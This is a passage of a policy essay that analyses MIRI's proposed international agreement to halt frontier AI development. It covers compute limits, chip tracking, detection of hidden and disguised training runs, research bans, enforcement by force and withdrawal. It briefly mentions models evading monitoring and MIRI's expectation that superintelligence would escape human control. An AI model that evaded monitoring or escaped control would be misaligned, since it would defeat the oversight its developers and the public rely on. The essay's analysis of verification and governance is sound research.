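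Nesov was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which described Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any treaty that relies on checking compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for instance, calls for publishing new algorithms and assumes that governments are monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its planners thought, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov answered that the outcome depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and estimated that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 FLOP with the improved methods of 2026.

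At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site of that size. After another year of sixfold progress, about 1,700 H100s could do the same job in that time, and that is close to the size at which Scher and colleagues are no longer sure a site would be found. So backslashN's worry seems premature for a treaty that took effect now, but it would become serious if governments waited another year or two.

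### Gains from post-training and run time

Training compute is also an inconsistent measure of capability, because developers can use it in different ways. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

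The main drawback is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for several models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

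Anthropic also warned that companies could shift their loss figures by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on loss might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A cap on total training compute partly avoids this problem. MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so a developer would gain nothing by moving compute there from pretraining unless reinforcement learning gave more capability per FLOP. The index scores suggest that it sometimes does, though they don't show how much compute went into each model's post-training.

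A training cap doesn't easily cover computing at run time. When one of OpenAI's o-series models works longer on a problem, its weights don't change, so MIRI's training limits don't apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They want to halt training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous to run, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would be more invasive. Aguirre's speed cap does apply at run time, but at about 100,000 H100s for a single system, it still allows a great deal of computing.

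*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the total compute that an AI company spends on making its models more capable, however it divides the work. The limit would cover post-training and experiments to develop better algorithms. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that sometimes counts harmless work as capabilities research to one that misses real capabilities research. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but then the company could not use compute above the limit for safety work.

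### Limits based on capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, and chose to limit compute only because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. Other proxies are no better, because a model's number of parameters rises with training compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. PauseAI's proposal does cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but the group admits that this part may be hard to enforce.

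A workable capability limit would restrict small models that are dangerous and allow large ones that are harmless. It would also not weaken as algorithms improved, because the result of testing whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train it.

Timing is the most serious difficulty. A dangerous model would already exist by the time anyone tested the finished version, and someone could steal or copy it. Testing at intervals during training would help if abilities appear gradually enough for the tests to catch them. *Taking control* adds that regulators would need a full list of dangerous scenarios and abilities, with an accurate test for each, and that neither the list nor the tests exist. People regularly discover new abilities in models that companies have already released to millions of users.

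METR's work at Anthropic shows that the evidence can be hard to interpret even when a company cooperates. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival government would have even less reason to accept conclusions based on evidence it could not see. On its website, METR warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

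Anthropic favours tracking general capability together with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, which would help, but each laboratory still does its own measuring. Even pretraining losses are not directly comparable, because companies calculate them with their own code.

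MIRI's draft sets its legal limits in terms of compute and uses capability tests to adjust them. Its technical body could examine new models and lower the thresholds if the models proved more capable than expected. States would have a limit they could measure, and the tests would not have to prove any single model safe. The tests would still have to be good enough to persuade both the United States and China that the thresholds should be lowered.

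## How compliance would be checked

States can enforce a limit on computing only if they know where the chips are and what they are being used for. These are separate problems, because even perfect monitoring of declared sites would not find chips hidden elsewhere. MIRI's draft agreement includes a detailed procedure for both, which tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

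Inspectors would start at the plants that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few plants are involved. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. Any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop producing AI chips. China's young chip industry would have to admit inspectors on the same terms.

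An owner who wanted to sell or move chips would have to give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval, even for a move within one country. The body would normally approve transfers between members and refuse transfers to outsiders. The rule for chipmaking machines would be stricter, with any sale requiring the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

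Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. It would also hand over a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations, connections and any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are and install cameras and other security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would send their chips to a guarded site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

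The 120-day deadline does not fit MIRI's own timetable. In an appendix, authorities monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but have two years for the smallest clusters. A state acting in good faith could therefore be in breach for more than a year.

If a chip broke, the register would still list it as working until officials certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap, repair them and use them unmonitored.

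### Where the chips are

Most methods for locating chips already exist, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What it shows | Cost in secrecy | Available now? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Who bought chips, and how many | Reveals customers and purchases | Yes | Smuggled chips drop out of the records |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips in a building | Foreigners enter commercial or military sites | Yes | Inspectors must know which building to visit |
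| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Low, and no consent needed | Yes | Small sites look ordinary |
| Electricity records | Heavy, constant power use | Reveals utilities' customer data | Yes | Smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false declarations | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | Yes | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
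| Location checks built into chips | A chip's approximate position | Low, and no visit needed | Not securely | An owner who breaks the chip's security can fake its position |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Public data support this conclusion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reported that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15% of them, though it looked only for large facilities. A government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors would probably do much better.

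Satellites work well for finding the largest data centres. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four that used less. Ten megawatts is roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. Large data centres need cooling towers or chiller plants that are unusual for buildings of their size, whereas the same equipment that cools a hospital or hotel can cool a site with 1,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure is based on this analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

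Whistleblowers could expose a site of any size. MIRI's draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. These protections would be more useful to an engineer in California than to someone on a Chinese military base who cannot leave the country.

If someone reported a suspicious building, another state could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site the host country has not declared. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Under MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection. MIRI's later agreement, from November 2025, requires consensus on a council that at first has only two members, the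 United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though refusing would look suspicious.

Governments may find it as hard to agree on the yearly number of inspections as on the voting rule. According to an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, the American and Soviet governments disagreed in 1963 over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. Each side based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on what seismologists had calculated. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed intrusive checks.

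### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten divide compliance checking into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power. The eight treaty and verification proposals they compared focus less on this search than on monitoring declared sites.

According to one estimate, a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state is actively concealing it. The same estimate gives a rough upper bound on hidden capacity of about a million chips, the number that might still lack a known owner after a thorough search of the records.

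The AI Futures Project made a similar estimate for its Plan A. According to *additional research for plan a*, an online discussion of that work, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before a deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One participant gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and another adds that this is before accounting for detection. Astral Codex Ten reports the estimate as the share of existing chips that would be found, 98.5%.

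At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A hundred thousand could complete a frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and 1.5 million could complete one in two days. On these estimates, a determined government could keep enough chips to train a frontier model in secret, at least for a while.

Smuggling makes compliance harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. They propose monitoring the black market and repair shops, and running sting operations against dealers. These measures would work best against private smugglers, because a government that wanted the chips for itself would have little reason to run the stings.

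MIRI's better answer to both smuggling and scattered chips is that the hidden stock could not easily grow. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret project could use only the chips it had hidden before the treaty, and those would wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that if production were controlled, states would need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty began. But that search would have to find the chips already hidden, however many there were.

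The danger from a hidden stock of computing power also depends on what other projects are doing. Plan A lets licensed projects add computing power but tightly limits new algorithms, so that licensed projects stay well ahead of any secret project. Under MIRI's halt, no lawful project would have that lead, so a secret project that rediscovered the forbidden methods could overtake everyone.

A cheating state might spread one training run over many small sites, each below the reporting limit. MIRI's agreement already banned this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the ban would have been hard to enforce. MIRI therefore added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster, so that owners would have to register any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulation, this nearly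 doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks at least one technician would almost certainly reveal the operation.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also ranks whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures, along with chip tracking, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary police and intelligence work. It argues that monitoring internet traffic would help little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out the sceptics' case that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if methods for training across distant sites keep improving. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. Models of that size are far behind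 the frontier, so MIRI's reply is convincing for now. It becomes weaker as better algorithms reduce the number of sites, and therefore people, that a secret run needs.

### What the chips are doing

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep running existing models on monitored chips, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model (inference) from training one on the same hardware.

Switching the chips off is the only method sure to work today. An inspector only needs to see that a machine has no power, which reveals almost nothing about its owner's work, but the owner can't use the machine while it is off. Under the draft, owners would have to switch their chips off wherever other checks could not give enough assurance.

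Developers would submit all their code and data before starting any of the medium-sized training runs that the draft allows. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, but the company would still have to show a foreign government how it trains its models. Prior approval also would not address undeclared runs.

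To catch those, states could keep accounts of computing time. A data centre would log what each chip did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether the results matched. If accurate entries covered nearly all the available time, too little would remain for a forbidden run. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because at a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% of computing time equals the use of a thousand chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Rerunning the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

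Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less information to inspectors. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data for training than for inference, so slow cables would hamper training but still allow inference. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising because it requires only small changes to existing equipment and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the advances that let developers train across distant sites also make such limits less effective, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that they are of "increasingly questionable" use.

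*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of technical monitoring. Security features inside the chips could record exactly what the chips did, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. Taps on the network cables would capture the data passing between chips so that it could be checked against the declared work. The taps could be added to existing chips, though a badly secured one would expose the model. Sensors that measure power use would reveal the least information but also provide the weakest evidence, so other computers would have to check whether the declared work explains the readings.

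Researchers tested the sensor approach several times in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already produce, so the monitoring did not slow them down. It trained a classifier on more than 1,400 recordings, and 59 of its 93 training workloads were disguised as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded 17 models running normally, training in several ways, and training in four disguised forms. In the configurations it tested, each weight update left a distinct trace that could remain visible even with inference before and after it.

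False alarms are as much of a problem as missed violations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp published earlier. At its default setting, it caught all three runs in which somebody trained a model alongside the declared work, but it also flagged as training every sample of one permitted activity, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. A classifier fitted to the monitored chip and its declared work did much better, catching all the hidden training of this kind and at least 76% of the samples in any run of the other kinds. Inspectors would therefore need honest recordings from each site before they could trust the alarm. The experiments also covered only disguises that researchers had thought of, and a state could spend years looking for others.

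Estimates of when such methods will be ready mostly run from one to five years:

- Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research. They thought one design, a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, could be ready for retrofitting in less than two.
- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, put monitoring of data centres within a few years' reach if governments made a serious effort. It would take dedicated hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified one for confidential checks.
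- Scher and colleagues allowed two to five years for secure controls inside the chips, and saw little progress in the year before they wrote.
- Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could probably evade the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance almost at once. A treaty signed now would therefore start with people on site and many chips switched off, and governments would have to accept those drawbacks for at least a year or two.

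Inspectors may also have to monitor inference more closely than MIRI planned. Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration this year suggests that this assumption is out of date. Power sensors cannot distinguish a permitted model doing forbidden research from one answering ordinary questions.

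### A comparison with START I

The nearest precedent for mutual inspection between rivals is START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), each side in such treaties declared the number, type and location of its weapons. The other side checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, and tracked missile tests by radar. Under START I, inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years.

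MIRI borrowed much of START's verification system. Its register corresponds to the START declarations. Its rule against housing AI chips with other computers resembles a START rule that kept missiles away from space-launch sites. START also required each side to share nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during tests, which sets a precedent for sharing data from chips. The treaty shows that hostile governments will open secret military sites to each other when they both want the limits.

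AI chips would be harder to check than missiles, which were large, had one purpose and could mostly be inspected by counting and measuring. The chips are small, number in the millions and mostly belong to private companies, and the same chip can do both lawful and forbidden work. To tell which it is doing, inspectors may have to examine the code and data that its owner most wants to protect.

START could also tolerate some cheating. Each side could keep 6,000 warheads, so a dozen hidden ones would have added 0.2% and changed little. MIRI believes that a single secret project could end in human extinction, so inspectors under its proposal would have far less room for error, and they would be looking for objects that are much easier to hide.

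## Membership, research bans, enforcement and exit in MIRI's agreement

Inspectors can report a violation, but governments must decide how to respond. MIRI's agreement would put the United States and China jointly in charge of the halt, and either could block most decisions.

### A council of two

The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other states with power over AI development. It could act only by consensus. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would do the daily work, and any council member could veto the agency's decisions.

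Other countries would have much less say. They could send a representative to the agency's research division, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But the council could amend the agreement without their consent, so a change agreed by the United States and China could bind Brazil or India against its will. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who already leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

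MIRI compares the council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear non-proliferation, but the two are not much alike. The IAEA board has 35 members and settles most questions by majority vote, so no single state can block it. MIRI's council would decide by consensus, so neither founder could loosen the halt alone, which is a strength. But the council would also find it hard to rule that either founder was in breach, because nothing in the draft prevents a member from voting on its own case.

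MIRI had earlier favoured a stronger central authority. Article VIII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave control of research to a division of an international agency. In the November 2025 version, American and Chinese intelligence services do much of the checking, and the agency must pass everything it learns to both governments. Superpowers would probably find this easier to accept, but smaller states would have to trust findings they couldn't check.

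Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is a special problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. The comparison is good, but chips matter far more to Taiwan's economy than nuclear power does. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, which would give Beijing a veto over TSMC's purchases of them.

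### What members would keep, and why rivals might join

Members could keep running existing models and buying new chips, as long as inspectors could monitor them. The agreement would encourage narrow systems for uses like drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of these from the compute ceiling. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the hardware. In a post on states that refuse to join, MIRI proposes that wealthy members help poorer ones with technical support and monitoring costs.

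Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would deprive members of useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, put secrets at risk during inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets.

To explain why rivals would accept this, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Germany. States in such alliances will also spend heavily when they feel threatened. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual economic output.

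The essay admits that superintelligence is not an outside enemy in the ordinary sense, and that people may not see the threat clearly. The timing also differs, because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill made his choice, whereas MIRI wants states to act before the enemy exists. MIRI notes that wartime coalitions last only as long as the threat. This is a serious weakness in a plan that might have to last for decades, since a successful halt would make the threat look more remote every year.

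### Which research the agreement would stop

Because better algorithms would erode the compute limits, and an approach quite unlike today's might need few chips, Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across scattered sites or otherwise evade the compute limits
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
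- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would divide this work into banned research and controlled research, which scientists could continue under monitoring. The ban would also cover people who fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list.

Whether a project is legal would depend mainly on whether it advances general abilities or serves a particular application, which is often hard to tell in advance. Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and a reviewer at the time might well have approved it as an application. One LessWrong reader summarised the article as a committee that decides what counts as dangerous research and bans it, and worried that the committee would face strong pressure to restrict too little. A member of MIRI's team replied that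 they did not yet have good answers about the details.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) still leaves that boundary open and asks how states could check compliance wherever it was drawn. Under the agreement, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's list of 28 measures goes further and includes rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that read a laboratory's code, reviews of papers before publication, sting operations, and secure offices where researchers could not bring their phones.

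How practical this is depends on how many people states would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Two governments could probably keep track of 5,000 people, but they could hardly track everyone who might have a useful idea.

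Testing such an idea can take very little hardware. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wanted to confirm a discovery would need more chips and would be easier to catch.

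The ban would therefore have to work mostly by making people unwilling to break it. Scher guesses that legal penalties and social stigma would cut the effort put into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold gain in efficiency that takes 2.6 to 4.2 years at current rates would take at least 26 to 42 years. On that guess, a fixed compute ceiling could remain useful for a halt lasting decades, but only with a research ban.

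The guess applies to human researchers, who fear prison and need salaries. Neither is true of an AI system that can do research, and anyone with its weights can copy it. Scher points out that once such systems are good enough, a secret project would need only chips, not scarce experts. Scher considers hidden data centres running such systems the hardest problem for the ban.

### The cost to free inquiry

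Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They expect theirs to cover a fairly broad range of AI research but do negligible damage to other fields. A ban on teaching and publishing would affect university courses and textbooks as well as company laboratories. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring tools for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The danger would be greatest in countries without independent courts, such as China, whose government would be one of the two running the system.

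Scher expects that the penalties might include prison, and Scher and colleagues suggest that states consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue banned work would still risk arrest. MIRI also proposes offering former AI developers paid positions in safer research. A precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in 1994. AI developers would cost far more to hire than unpaid Soviet physicists did, but the expense would be small compared with what companies now spend on AI.

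### Precedents for restricting science

Scher and colleagues offer nuclear secrecy as their main precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

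Nuclear secrecy had a large advantage that secrecy about AI lacks, because a country that learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium and a huge industrial plant to produce it. The American government had also controlled most of the knowledge from the beginning, whereas AI methods are already published in thousands of papers and known to many companies. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after the Act.

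Cryptography is a closer comparison because it is also software, and restrictions on it have a worse record. The United States treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996. Yet an American programmer released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Scher and colleagues mention the cryptography rules as a legal model without discussing how poorly they worked.

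At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, which shows that scientists sometimes accept limits on their own field. But they wrote those limits themselves, and the American government relaxed its rules within a few years as the work proved safer than the biologists had feared. AI researchers would be accepting rules made by others, with no end date.

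A government could also hide a banned programme from its treaty partners. Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large AI research effort. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it banned. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only from defectors. This is a reason not to rely on intelligence services, and it supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers.

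Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, which may still fail. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, which people generally consider a success. MIRI's agreement could not survive even one comparable failure.

### From export denial to force

The coalition would first use its control of chips against countries that stay out. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks outsiders would be virtually unable to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and their existing chips would wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries. The coalition would take stronger measures if a state or company still seemed to be heading for superintelligence.

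| Measure | Whom it targets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell chips or chipmaking machines | Countries outside the agreement | The technical body, which would normally refuse |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of hardware | Members that break the rules | The council, by consensus |
| Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Members or outsiders | Individual states; the council can call for sanctions |
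| Cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strikes | Anyone with an active or imminent superintelligence project | Any member; the council reviews the action |

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter period so that accusers would be more willing to wait for a ruling before acting.

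Article XII calls the use of force a "Protective Action". The attacking state would need credible evidence, would have to limit civilian harm, and could not try to seize territory or overthrow a government. It would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these requirements.

A single state could launch an airstrike on its own judgment, even though the council needs a consensus to rule against a member. The council would review the strike afterwards, also by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The limits on force would therefore restrain these two countries, the strongest members, only as far as they chose.

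The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree over whether this covers even an attack that is about to happen, and a training run that might produce a dangerous AI months later is a more remote threat. States can't get around the Charter with another treaty, because the Charter takes precedence. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliation, and it might have nuclear weapons.

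### Whether the agreement would make war more likely

Critics think all this would probably lead to war. A reader responding to *The Coalition* argued that it would be "very risky" for the United States and China to fight each other over AI, but much less risky for them to keep it from countries further behind in AI. The reader hoped they would act as Washington and Moscow had when both kept their own nuclear weapons and worked to stop others from acquiring them.

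MIRI replies that states which understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project with or without a treaty. The agreement would give them inspections, a way to settle disputes and other forms of pressure to try first. Scher and colleagues add that force has to be available as a last resort, or the agreement would not deter leaders who see superintelligence as a prize. They accept that a treaty could leave this threat unstated, as similar treaties often do, but think that stating it makes deterrence more effective. They consider racing towards superintelligence more dangerous than the agreement, even with all its drawbacks.

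That reply is persuasive if the evidence against the target is sound and the fighting stays limited, but neither is certain. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They leave out the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the United States and Britain went to war over weapons that turned out not to exist. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than such weapons programmes, so mistakes of this kind seem more likely under an AI treaty. A government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence would also be under great pressure to strike before it was sure.

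Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage, without a treaty banning superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two co-authors proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival using AI to seek dominance would disable the rival's project, with a cyberattack if possible or missiles if necessary. This threat would deter each state from trying. AI development could continue, and the great powers would cooperate to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

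MAIM would require much less of governments than a halt, since they wouldn't have to ban research or accept a permanent ceiling. MIRI objects that some companies and leaders want superintelligence too badly for threats to deter them, so a coalition must make it impossible to build. Under MAIM, each state would also have to judge when a rival had gone too far, while AI on all sides grew more capable. MIRI's agreement keeps the same threat as a backup, but its compute limits make it clearer to both sides what would provoke an attack.

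### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no expiry date. Under Article XV, a member could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording from older arms treaties. MIRI's conditions for leaving are much harsher than those in the older treaties. During that year, the departing state would have to destroy or give up all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

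A small country under pressure from both superpowers might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling nearly all its AI data centres because a treaty it was leaving required it. A superpower that wanted to race would more likely give no notice and restart the chips on its own territory. With 100,000 H100s, a frontier-scale training run would take about a month, so the other side would have little time to respond.

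Scher and colleagues describe several ways to make a sudden exit harder. Each superpower could install a switch capable of permanently disabling the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The draft requires none of these measures, though the council could limit chip production so that no member built up a large surplus to use after leaving.

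On LessWrong, a reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would sign away power it could never recover, adding that the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan after the Second World War to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control. A member of MIRI's team admitted having no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in these, but argued that leaders who signed would already be frightened of superintelligence and would not want to lose their chips or risk an attack by leaving. That is plausible for the leaders who sign, but over several decades their successors might be less afraid.

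### How the halt would end

MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once it knows how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end when researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The agreement's fifteen articles include none of these conditions. The council would decide when to lift the restrictions, and either founding member could keep them in place indefinitely.

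Supporters of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for slower development under international control, argued on LessWrong that MIRI's agreement lacks an exit plan. A defender replied that the council could relax the rules once developers produced credible safety cases, and that today's planners should leave the details to people who would know more by then. A Plan A supporter answered that if the council did approve further development, the world would be back in something like Plan A, but would have lost time it could have spent on safety research with better models.

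The two sides disagree mainly about how alignment research makes progress. Plan A's supporters think more capable AI, under close supervision, could help solve alignment and would let researchers test their methods on the kind of system they worry about. They also fear that a long halt would collapse before the research was finished, as similar arrangements often did in their war games. MIRI thinks early human-level AI may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that AI strong enough to do so might already be too dangerous to use.

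The critics are right that the agreement has a procedure for ending the halt but no test for when to end it. But a precise test written now would probably be wrong, and Plan A also depends on later judgments about which safety cases to accept. The more serious complaint is that safety research could be lost. The technical body can exempt safety work from the compute ceiling, but any council member could veto the exemption, so researchers could not count on getting one.

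### The fear of entrenched power

A body that can track chips, inspect training runs and decide what scientists may study could also help governments entrench their power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it would be greater without an agreement. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They propose limiting abuse by keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control among countries and opening decisions to scrutiny.

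This argument should appeal most to people who doubt MIRI's other claims. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control, in which case nobody would be able to use it to rule. People who think developers can keep control have reason to fear a tiny group with unmatched power, but they might rather regulate the companies or divide access to the technology than give the United States and China joint authority for decades.

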